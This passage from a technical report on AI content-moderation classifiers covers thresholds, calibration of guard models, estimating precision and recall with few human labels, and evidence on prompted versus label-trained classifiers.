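A higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more violations, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common violations are. In Hu's test, GPT‑4.1 mini's false positive rate was 4 percentage points lower than GPT‑5.4 mini's and its miss rate was 5.5 points higher, so choosing between them is like choosing between two thresholds. In a million posts of which 1% violate the policy, those differences would mean 39,600 fewer wrong flags and 550 more missed violations. An operator removing spam might accept that, but one looking for threats of violence might not. The reduction in wrong flags would probably be smaller on real traffic,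 which has fewer harmless posts that look harmful than the benchmarks do.

A higher threshold doesn't help much if the classifier ranks posts by topic. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Post | Correct verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling my leftover oxycodone, message me." | violates | 0.95 |
| "Can I drink while I'm taking the diazepam my doctor prescribed?" | allowed | 0.80 |
| "Got some spare blues if anyone's struggling." | violates | 0.60 |

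"Blues" is slang for certain pills. Any threshold high enough to allow the diazepam question also allows the coded offer of "blues", so the forum needs a classifier that scores the offer higher than the question.

Adding independent reasons to flag a post increases false positives, the opposite of raising the threshold. GLiGuard can flag prompts based on its overall safety verdict alone, or it can also flag any prompt that it assigns a harm category or jailbreak strategy. In its developers' tests, using all three checks instead of the verdict alone raised F1 from 93.4 to 98.7 on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains unambiguous safety tests, but lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation set because of false positives on ambiguous prompts.

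Zaratiana and colleagues chose the safety verdict plus harm categories as the default because it had the best average F1 across five benchmarks. One of the five, HarmBench, contains only harmful prompts, as *ExpGuard* (2026) points out, so flagging more prompts can only improve the score on it. On the moderation set, the default scored four points below the safety verdict alone. A forum with many ambiguous posts might do better with the safety verdict alone.

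### Judging the answer as well as the request

A chatbot operator can wait for the chatbot's answer before deciding whether to block an exchange. If a user asks how much diazepam is dangerous with alcohol, and the chatbot gives a warning and suggests calling a pharmacist, the operator has little reason to block it. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, roughly halved refusals on real traffic and showed no sign of missing more attacks, but it cost 50% more to run.

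If GLiGuard classifies a chatbot's response as a refusal, it marks the response safe, whatever its other checks found. This avoids flagging a refusal just because it mentions the harmful subject. But a harmful answer would get through if GLiGuard misclassified it as a refusal.

Lek and colleagues warn that a guard reading both the request and the answer may judge the answer by the request, because harmful requests and harmful answers usually occur together in training data. It could then flag a careful answer to an alarming question. Their model reduces this risk by scoring only the words of the answer and using the request as context.

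A guard that classifies requests well can still classify answers poorly. In Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison of seven guards, PolyGuard had the highest average F1 on harmful requests (89.4) but the lowest F1 on the answers in XSTest (63.4). WildGuard scored 94.7 on the same answers.

Forum posts often have a thread that provides context, even though they don't come with a chatbot's answer. For example, "Yes, that is the one" could confirm the name of a medicine or complete a sale, and the previous post would usually make clear which. Including that post in the prompt could prevent both wrong flags and missed violations, but the model would have more text to process. The forum would also need to specify that the verdict applies only to the new post. Otherwise, the classifier might flag a harmless reply to a drug advert because of the advert's words.

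## Measuring accuracy and setting thresholds with few labels

A forum can build or prompt a classifier without labelling any posts, but someone who knows the policy has to judge some real posts to check whether the classifier's verdicts match it. Those posts also have to be new. If volunteers reworded the drug rule until a model agreed with their golden set, the model will probably do better on that set than on next week's posts. A small forum can label only a few posts, so it matters which ones the volunteers choose.

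### Precision needs few labels

To estimate precision, volunteers read a random sample of flagged posts. If 170 of 200 break the rule, the estimate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.85 ± 0.05

The true precision is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

### Recall needs far more

Take again a million posts with 10,000 violations, of which the classifier catches 9,000. At 85% precision it flags about 10,600 posts, and the remaining 989,400 contain the 1,000 violations it missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts will contain about one of these, and the estimate depends heavily on luck:

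| Missed violations in the sample | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 75% or lower |

Volunteers can do better by reading more of the unflagged posts that scored just below the threshold, where missed violations are likelier. They then have to reweight the results, because they chose some posts more often than others. If a post had a probability *q* of entering the sample, it counts as 1/*q* posts. Here they read 1,000 unflagged posts, half from each score band:

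| Score | Posts | Read | Violations found | Each counts as | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 up to the threshold | 20,000 | 500 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Below 0.1 | 969,400 | 500 | 0 | 1,939 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 9,000 / 9,800, or 92%. The upper band's estimate is fairly precise, at 800 ± 340, but the lower band's is much less certain. If a random sample of *n* posts contains no violations, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 500 posts that is 0.6%, or 5,800 violations, which would reduce recall to 58%. Sampling by score counts near misses well, but volunteers would still have to read many low-scoring posts to rule out a large group of violations that the classifier wrongly gave low scores, such as offers in new slang.

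*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a platform that uses a model to guide which posts it samples and a language model to label them. The platform produces daily estimates of the prevalence of violating content, with confidence intervals, and breaks them down in many ways from a single sample. The estimates are weighted to correct for how the platform chose the posts, but the weights do not correct for the language model's labelling errors.

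### Combining human labels with model verdicts

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to correct for a model's errors. A model judges a large number of posts, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the model's count is off. For a proportion, the estimate is

estimate = *M* − (*m* − *h*)

*M* is the share of the large set that the model flags, *m* is the share of the small sample that it flags, and *h* is the share of the small sample that people judge to be violations.

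Suppose members have reported 100,000 posts and the forum wants to know how many really break its rules. The model flags 32% of them. Volunteers label another 500 reported posts and find 125 violations (25%), while the model flags 150 (30%), including 35 that the volunteers allow, and misses 10 that they don't. The estimate is 32 − (30 − 25) = 27%. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / 500 + variance of its verdicts / 100,000)

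An error here is the model's verdict minus the human label, so it is 1, 0 or −1.

| | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model verdicts alone | 32% | unknown bias |
| 500 human labels alone | 25% | ±3.8 points |
| Both combined | 27% | ±2.6 points |

The forum would need about 1,060 human labels to reach the same margin without the model. The method makes no assumption about the model's quality, but it requires that the labelled posts come from the same population as the other posts and that nobody tuned the model on them.

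A poor model can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's verdicts a weight λ, so the estimate becomes λ*M* + (*h* − λ*m*). A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

The weight matters when violations are rare, because a few false positives can then outnumber the real violations. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a fairly good model, but with its precision and recall on random Bluesky posts, the original method would narrow the interval for prevalence by only about 5%. A weight of about 0.54 would narrow it by 20%, which is still modest.

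*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method on a task close to moderation. The method estimates the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines, using three inexpensive language models and a limited number of human labels. It needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed 742. Both need more labels than a random sample of a size fixed in advance, which would take only about 380, because they let the auditor check the result after every label and stop at any time. Misinformation made up 55% of the headlines, so the test doesn't show how many labels the method would save on a platform where violations are rare.

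### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often posts violate the policy, so that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 are violations. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group verdicts by confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the verdict it chose, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

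ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If 800 verdicts average 97% confidence but are right 90% of the time, and another 200 average 70% confidence but are right 65% of the time, the ECE is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% on users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbots' answers, from MD-Judge. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so a high F1 is little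 evidence that a model's scores can be used as probabilities.

Lek and colleagues later measured newer guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven benchmarks. The figures are ECE in per cent.

| | Average | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8 billion parameters) | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
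| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 11.9 | 2.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 12.7 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |

The spread within each row matters more than the differences between averages. A guard can be well calibrated on one benchmark and off by more than 20 points on another, so a published average doesn't show what a score of 0.8 means under the forum's drug rule.

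The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number *T* that developers fit on labelled examples. With *T* = 2, a gap of 3.0 between the logits shrinks to 1.5, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Scaling doesn't change the order of the posts, so it can't help a classifier that ranks the diazepam question above a coded offer. When Liu and colleagues fitted *T* on one benchmark and applied it to the rest, the original Llama Guard's average ECE on answers fell only from 22.7% to 19.4%.

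They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures how strongly the model leans towards "safe" or "unsafe" when the content is blank, then divides out that bias. This improved most guards slightly on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%, and an operator without labels couldn't tell whether it had helped or hurt. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to give the same verdict on reworded text cut ECE by 35–40% for Llama Guard models on one benchmark, though the eight-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%.

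### Choosing the threshold

Calibrated scores would let the forum calculate its threshold. If a post violates the policy with probability *p*, flagging it risks a wrong flag with probability 1 − *p*, and leaving it up risks a missed violation with probability *p*. The forum should flag the post when

*p* > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed drug offer is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. But if posts that score 0.1 violate the rule 25% of the time, the forum will leave them up even though 25% is above the threshold.

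The forum's volunteers can label a few hundred posts spread across the score bands and set the threshold where the share of violations drops below 20%. This works even if the scores' exact values are unreliable, as long as the share of violations rises with the score.

Keeping the default threshold of 0.5 can greatly reduce a classifier's F1. Lek and colleagues used it for every guard because operators often don't know the prevalence they would need to tune it, and Zaratiana and colleagues also used it for GLiGuard. On one benchmark of chatbot answers, the two-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91 but an F1 of only 26% at 0.5. It ranked the answers well, so a different threshold would have given a much better F1.

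Operators who send uncertain posts to human reviewers also need to set a confidence threshold above which the classifier decides on its own. *UniGuard* tests a threshold chosen to maximise F1 while the classifier still decides at least 80% of development cases. Without that minimum, a classifier could get a high F1 by deciding only the easy posts and leaving the rest to reviewers.

### When a reasoning model returns only a verdict

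Reasoning makes thresholds harder to use. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to classify unsafe text and took its score from the verdict token. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe items, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. The model's confidence rose as it reasoned, including when its verdict was wrong. In one case, the probability that another Llama model assigned to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%.

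Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem. These are average recall figures for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at the same 1% limit:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence is too coarse for fine adjustments, and the "high" or "low" confidence field that OpenAI suggests for gpt-oss-safeguard is probably coarser still.

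Running the model several times to see whether its verdicts change may not reveal many of its mistakes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that when a three-billion-parameter guard redid its reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Its F1 on harmful text answers was about 79%, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes.

If the model can also answer without reasoning, the forum can take the score from that mode and use the reasoning mode for explanations. Chegini and colleagues also got good results by averaging the scores from both modes, but they tested this on detecting unsupported answers rather than unsafe content.

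If a service returns only a verdict, the forum has a single combination of precision and recall, which it can measure by having volunteers read samples of flagged and unflagged posts. The forum can change this combination only by changing the prompt. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain raised its recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat. That experiment used token scores, so the forum would need to check how such an instruction affects verdicts returned without scores.

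### Disagreement among reviewers

Reviewers' mistakes limit how accurate a classifier can appear. If each reviewer independently mislabels 5% of posts, two reviewers will disagree on 9.5% of posts, and a perfect classifier will score only 95% against either one's labels. A classifier that scores 98% against one reviewer has probably learned some of that reviewer's mistakes.

The problem is worse when violations are rare. Among the random Bluesky posts in ModerationBench, annotators disagreed on 31 and finally labelled only 24 to 27 unsafe. If a different person had settled the disputes, every model's precision and recall could have changed.

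A third reviewer can catch careless slips, but a majority vote on "How much diazepam is a fatal dose?" only records which reading of the policy had more supporters. The forum could report accuracy separately for posts on which reviewers agreed, and refer the rest to the policy writer. It could also compare how often the model agrees with each volunteer and how often the volunteers agree with one another. Once these rates are equal, single reviewers' labels can't reliably show whether a newer model is better. The comparison is fair only if volunteers label the posts before seeing the model's labels.

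### Checks that need no labels

Operators can compare verdicts from two models, or from two wordings of the policy, as CoPE's developers did with binocular labelling. If every post has one correct verdict, exactly one of two models is wrong wherever they disagree, which gives

sum of the two error rates = share of disagreements + 2 × share of shared errors

Without labels, the forum can count the posts on which two models disagree, but not the posts that both get wrong. The disagreements therefore give only a minimum for the models' average error rate. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 1,000 posts, and both wrongly flag the same 60 medication questions. Counting only the disagreements gives an average error rate of 2%, but the true average is 8%.

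Different models can make the same errors. All seven language models in Yue and Vance's study over-flagged comments containing "you", so comparing them with each other could have missed much of the problem.

When violations are rare, the share of posts flagged gives an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate without any labels. If a classifier flags 0.5% of posts, its false-positive rate can be at most about 0.5%, because wrong flags can't outnumber all flags. The forum can also watch for sudden changes in the share flagged, which might follow an unannounced update to a hosted model. Neither check gives any information about recall.

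Choosing posts on which the models disagree is still a good way to select what volunteers read, as long as they also read a random sample of posts on which the models agree. If they find no errors in a random sample of 300, the error rate among all the posts on which the models agree is probably below 1%. On a forum where 1% of posts are violations, an error rate just below 1% could still mean that the models miss most of the violations.

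## How accuracy compares with classifiers trained on labels

Once the forum's volunteers have labelled a few hundred posts to test a classifier, they could label enough more to train one. The months of extra work would be worthwhile only if the trained classifier made clearly fewer mistakes than a model that reads the drug rule. Few published comparisons establish which approach is more accurate, because most give one side an advantage unrelated to the method.

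### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison has to meet four conditions:

- Both classifiers enforce the same policy, and the prompted model receives all of it, including the exceptions.
- Both classify the same items, none of which helped to train a classifier or to word a prompt.
- The people who made the reference labels followed that same policy.
- The thresholds are comparable, for example because both classifiers wrongly flag the same share of harmless posts.

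Anthropic's test of prompted against trained constitutional classifiers failed the first condition, since its prompt left out the lists of prohibited and permitted categories.

Testing both classifiers on the same posts also makes the comparison more precise, because only the posts that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 500 posts, the prompted model alone classifies 15 correctly and the label-trained classifier alone classifies 30 correctly. The label-trained classifier leads by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 2.6 points. If the forum had tested each classifier on a separate set of 500 posts and found the same accuracies, 90% and 93%, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, too wide to show which was better.

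Comparisons most often go wrong because the reference labels follow a different policy from the one the prompted model was given. If a benchmark's annotators followed a policy that differs from the forum's rule on 10% of the items, a model that applies the forum's rule perfectly will score 90%. A classifier trained on the benchmark's own labels can learn the annotators' policy and score 95%. It then appears five points more accurate, although the prompted model made no mistakes under the forum's rule.

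The mismatch also hides improvements. If the prompted model applies its own policy correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are no more common where the policies differ, its score is

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

An improvement from 90% to 95% appears as a rise from 82% to 86%.

When violations are uncommon, a difference between the forum's rule and the annotators' policy lowers F1 much more than accuracy. Suppose the annotators marked 100 of 1,000 posts as violations, and the forum's rule allows 50 of those but prohibits 50 others. The policies differ on 10% of posts, so a model that follows the forum's rule perfectly has an accuracy of 90% against the annotators' labels. But only 50 of its 100 flags match the annotators' violations, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

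OpenAI's ToxicChat test of gpt-oss-safeguard has this weakness, because the prompt came from OpenAI's policies and the labels came from four outside researchers. The models' F1 scores were about 80%, and some of the shortfall may be due to disagreement about what counts as toxic.

Thresholds can distort a comparison just as badly. In the Meta study *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored one reasoning model in two ways on the same task. At 90% precision, the model found 5% of violations when the score came from a single verdict, and 59% when it gave a first verdict, answered some narrower questions and then gave a final verdict. A label-trained classifier with 30% recall at the same precision would have beaten the first version and lost to the second.

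### Fine-tuned models on Reddit

According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform the model reasoning from a policy. OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. Acknowledging this advantage goes against the company's interest in promoting its model, which gives the claim some weight. But OpenAI published no figures to support it, and the report's comparisons include no label-trained classifier, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

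Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) published figures for this comparison in *SLM-Mod*, though the models they tested are now old. They took 10,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed, from each of 15 Reddit communities. For each community, they fine-tuned three small models (8 to 12 billion parameters) on 8,000 of the comments. They then compared these with larger models that were given the community's rules and the preceding comment but were not fine-tuned.

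The fine-tuned models averaged between 72.5% and 77.9% accuracy, while the best prompted models, GPT‑4o and GPT‑4o-mini, averaged 65.8%. The best fine-tuned models had 22 points more recall than the best prompted ones, but about 8 points less precision. Part of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from the prompted models' higher threshold for removing a comment. The best fine-tuned model also ranked comments better than the best prompted model on test sets in which only 1%, 5% or 10% of comments were removals.

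The reference labels favoured the fine-tuned models. The labels came from removals that were older than the rules in the prompt, as in Kumar and colleagues' study of GPT‑3.5. A fine-tuned model could learn the old rules from those removals, while a prompted model had only the newer rules.

The small models also learned local customs from the labels. In one debating community, members award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and moderators remove comments that misuse it. The small models were trained on removed comments such as "Then delta this mannn" and learned to remove similar ones, including a few that moderators had left up. The researchers checked these apparent errors against the rule and agreed with the models' decisions. But the small models also wrongly removed "Very succinctly stated", a short reply to a long comment, which all three large models allowed.

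Adding two or four labelled comments to the prompt had little effect on GPT‑4o's accuracy. Prompted models may also overlook some kinds of rules. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GPT‑3.5 cited 87% of the rules that prohibit something but only 71% of the rules about format.

### Tests with newer models

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested newer models on the harder task of predicting whether a community would value a comment. It used 75,000 Reddit comments from 15 communities. The half counted as valued had more upvotes than 95% of the comments in their community, and the other half fell below the 70th percentile. The table shows the chance that a model ranks a random comment from the valued half above a random one from the other half, where 0.5 is guessing.

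| | Ranking score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small classifier trained for each community | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| GPT‑4o, best prompt | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT‑5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Showing GPT‑4o the community's description and the previous comment raised its score only to 0.62.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The language models returned only verdicts, which usually produce a lower ranking score than finely graded scores do. The plain prompt also encouraged the models to say no too often, because it asked whether a comment was in the top 5% for upvotes when half the test comments were. With plain prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the valued comments.

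Upvotes don't record whether content breaks a written policy either, so the test can't show how well a model enforces one. It does show that labels are hard to replace when nobody has written down the standard, in this case what each community liked. The trained classifiers could learn some of that from thousands of examples.

*CARO* (2026) reports results that favour training on labels for more conventional moderation, including politically harmful content and biased language. Plain fine-tuning on labels reached an F1 of 84.2%, higher than every general-purpose model and specialised guard in the comparison. Only CARO itself, a model trained to reason by analogy, scored higher, at 89.2%.

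### One model with the policy and with 40,000 labels

Lu and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison when they tested CaseLaw, the system that looks up past decisions. They ran two versions of the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 5,000 posts about antagonism between men and women. One version received only policy information in its prompt, while they also fine-tuned the other on 40,000 posts that the company's moderators had labelled.

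The average F1 over the four risk levels was 49.8% for the prompted model and 76.8% for the fine-tuned version of the same model. (Both averages are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.) The 27-point gap is strong evidence that the labels contained information the prompt lacked.

That information was probably where the moderators drew the lines between risk levels. The written definitions describe a low-risk post as restrained in tone, a medium-risk post as showing a clear antagonistic tendency, and a high-risk post as strongly antagonistic. They give the order of the levels but not the boundaries, which the 40,000 examples show. The forum's rule about drug offers depends much less on such judgements, so labels would probably add less to it. Lu and colleagues also built the benchmark themselves, and a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap.

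### Adding decided cases to the same rules

Another way to measure what labels contribute is to add decided cases to a prompt that already contains the rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) did this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev had to name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. In the second condition, it also saw the five most similar past cases with their verdicts. The table shows how often its answer was exactly right.

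| | Rules only | Rules and five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Test set covering many Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy, with 41 categories | 29.4% | 51.6% |

The policy, the test items and the possible answers stayed the same, so the cases caused the improvement. The gain was larger in the six big communities, possibly because each had hundreds of decided discussions to search, which made a close match more likely. When a second model, Laya, was given the cases, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the big communities and rose by only 1.4 points on the wider Reddit test.

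The wider Reddit test also shows how much a written rule can leave out. Half its comments broke a rule, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. GPT‑5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 55.0% given only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful context. It named the right rule for 40.9% of the violations but wrongly flagged about 31% of the compliant comments. Mazzoni and Failla did not include a classifier fine-tuned on these communities, so their results don't show how much better one would have done.

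### Labels made under another policy

A classifier trained on labels has no special advantage if the labels came from a different policy. Mazzoni and Failla compared Jev with Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers whose training data didn't include either test set. On tweets labelled for offensive language, the best Detoxify version had higher accuracy than Jev (81.0% against 74.4%) and almost the same F1 (65.7% against 66.1%). On another set of offensive posts, Jev's F1 was 65.5%, and no version of Detoxify exceeded 57.0%. In these tests, Jev received only the question of whether the post was offensive, with no written policy or past cases.

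*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that had a similar result. Hosted language models detected toxic comments with 70–73% accuracy, significantly better than Google's Perspective API, while the open Llama 2 did much worse. An operator choosing between a ready-made toxicity classifier and a prompted model can't assume that the classifier will be as accurate as one trained on the operator's own labels.

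Bluesky's deployed system is a poor stand-in for a label-trained classifier. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Bluesky automates only six of its nine labels, using Hive's classifier, which is built around Hive's own categories, and human moderators assign the other three.

The system's low recall therefore shows how much Bluesky's whole operation left unlabelled by the researchers' standards, not how well a classifier trained under Bluesky's policy would do. The researchers collected 11.9 million of Bluesky's labels during the study, which might have been enough to train such a classifier, but they compared only prompted models, safety classifiers and the deployed system.

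Mazzoni and Failla's results on the same benchmark suggest such labels would help. When they replaced the images with written descriptions and gave Jev the five most similar labelled posts, its F1 rose from 73.2% to 79.1%. Some of the gain may come from how the benchmark was built, because a news organisation's post probably resembles other organisations' posts, all of which are safe.

### What a policy change does to each method

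A label-trained classifier keeps enforcing the old policy until someone retrains it. How much this matters depends on how many verdicts the change affects. Let *L* be the classifier's accuracy under the old policy, *P* the prompted model's accuracy under either policy, and *c* the share of posts whose correct verdict changes. If the classifier's errors are as common on those posts as on others, its new accuracy is

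(1 − *c*)*L* + *c*(1 − *L*)

The two methods are then equally accurate when

*c* = (*L* − *P*) / (2*L* − 1)

If *L* is 95% and *P* is 90%, a change that affects 5.6% of the posts removes the classifier's lead. If *P* is 80%, the change has to affect 16.7% of the posts.

Lu and colleagues simulated a policy change that altered 20% of the labels. The fine-tuned model's average F1 fell to 65.4%, about what one would expect if it had kept applying the old policy. The prompted model's F1 fell much less but was still far lower. A classifier trained on the old policy can therefore remain more accurate overall than a prompted model if its original lead was large enough.

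However, overall accuracy is misleading just after a policy change. If the forum changes a rule in a way that reverses the correct label for 1% of posts, a classifier trained on the old labels with 95% accuracy drops only to 94.1%, but it gets 95% of the affected posts wrong. Members will judge the new rule by those posts. A prompted model at least has the new wording in its prompt.

How well it would use that wording is less certain. The study of prompted models on Bluesky describes easy updating as a potential advantage but leaves open the effect of real policy changes. In policy-flip tests, some models barely respond to an edited rule, so an operator should test the change before relying on it.

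### Rare harms and new categories

Labels are hardest to collect for rare violations. Liu and colleagues report that trained expert reviewers at Meta produce a few hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, a team labelling random posts would need about 32 years to find 500 examples of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of posts. Searching for likely violations is much faster but tends to miss unfamiliar kinds.

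An average score can hide a shortage of cases in one category. When Lu and colleagues gave CaseLaw's library eight times as many cases for its largest category as for its smallest, recall in the worst category dropped from 76.6% to 51.4%.

A new category, such as nicotine vapes on the forum, has no labels at all. The old classifier would catch an offer of vapes only if the offer resembled a drug advert. Fixed-taxonomy classifiers did badly on DynaBench's unfamiliar rules for much the same reason. A prompted model may also apply the new category badly, but its owner can find that out the day the category is added.

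### Meta's study of small label sets

The number of labels a trained model needs to outperform a prompted one depends on how the developer uses them. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks drawn from Meta's production data. They identify the tasks only by number, but in each one the model judges whether an item violates a policy and can receive details of the account that posted it.

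In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several reasoned answers to each example, and training makes the better ones more likely. With rewards *R*₁ to *R*_N for the *N* answers, answer *i* gets the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model judges the leftover-pills post four times, gets it right three times, and earns 1 point for each correct verdict. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct verdict has an advantage of about 0.6 and the wrong one about −1.7. If all four verdicts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

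Reinforcement learning on 661 examples for the first task and 200 for the third often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples. Applying reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 points, and the gain was smaller after fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

The researchers then looked for the most useful training examples. They had the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 classify each example from the first task six times. They called an example easy if every answer was right, hard if every answer was wrong, and a disagreement if the answers differed. The table shows the results of training on different subsets.

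| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreements and easy examples | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy examples | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreements | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 61 disagreements did as well as the full set. This fits the formula, because those are the examples where the answers receive different rewards. Disagreements can be found without labels, so the forum's volunteers could label only those posts.

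Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs 10 to 100 times less data than supervised fine-tuning. There are several reasons to treat this as a rough estimate:

- The examples for reinforcement learning were of high quality, and the team sampled them in the same way as its test standard. The researchers don't describe the larger supervised sets as equally good, so some of the saving may come from better labels.
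- The figure of 100 combines the 61-example result with supervised results from a different Qwen model.
- The reported F1 for Qwen3 on the first task is 0.87 with 677 examples, but the best in another of the paper's tables is 0.61. The researchers don't explain the difference, and the sizes of the subsets above don't add up.

The method also replaces labelling with computation. On the first task, recall at 90% precision was 17% when the model wrote 8 answers per example and 65% when it wrote 64. In another experiment, raising the number of samples processed before each update from 128 to 1,024 increased recall from 18% to 81%. A small operator that used the same number of labels but less computation might get a very poor classifier.

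The model in the study had the policy in its prompt during training and when it classified content, and every correctness reward depended on a human label, so the study also doesn't compare using labels with using none. It shows that a developer can combine a written policy with a few hundred good labels. Policy makers at Meta write roughly that many when they first define a standard, before the months it takes to train reviewers and collect thousands more.

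### Where the learning curves cross

Lu and colleagues provide a more complete learning curve by varying the number of labelled cases in CaseLaw's library while keeping the test posts and the mix of labels the same.

| Labelled cases | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.3% |
| 20,000 | 78.4% |
| 40,000 | 83.8% |

The prompted Qwen model scored 49.8% on the same task. The library was already well ahead with 1,000 cases and would have matched that score with fewer, though setting the similarity thresholds took another 5,000 labelled posts. The library was still improving at 40,000 cases, with the last doubling adding 5.4 points.

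A more accurate prompted model would take more labelled cases to overtake. If one had scored 75%, the library would have needed more than 5,000 cases. On a task where the written rule settles nearly every post, a label-trained classifier might need a very large training set to gain the last few points of accuracy, or might never overtake the prompted model. In *SLM-Mod*, 8,000 comments per community were enough for a clear lead over GPT‑4o, but the main results use only that training size, so they don't show how many comments were needed to overtake it.

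The forum's volunteers could measure how accuracy changes with the number of labelled posts by setting aside a few hundred posts for testing and training classifiers on 100, 200, 400 and 800 others. If accuracy is still rising at 800 and is close to the prompted model's, more labelling may be worthwhile. If it levels off well below the prompted model's, the volunteers' time is better spent clarifying the policy.

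### Which method suits which conditions

The conditions in the table can favour different methods for the same platform. A large platform may have plenty of labels but a policy that changes every month. It could keep a label-trained classifier for the stable rules and use a prompted model for a changed rule until it has relabelled enough posts. For a small forum, low volume and a lack of labels both favour prompting.

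| Condition | Situation | Method the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label supply | Only enough to test with | Policy-as-prompt | Training would use up the test labels |
| Label supply | A few hundred careful labels | A model that reads the policy and also learns from the labels or sees them as past cases | Liu and colleagues; Mazzoni and Failla |
| Label supply | Thousands or more | Label-trained classifier | Lu and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues, with older models |
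| Policy stability | Stable for many months | Label-trained classifier, if labels are available | Same studies |
| Policy stability | Frequent changes | Policy-as-prompt, or a case library that moderators correct | Good evidence for the library, less for prompting |
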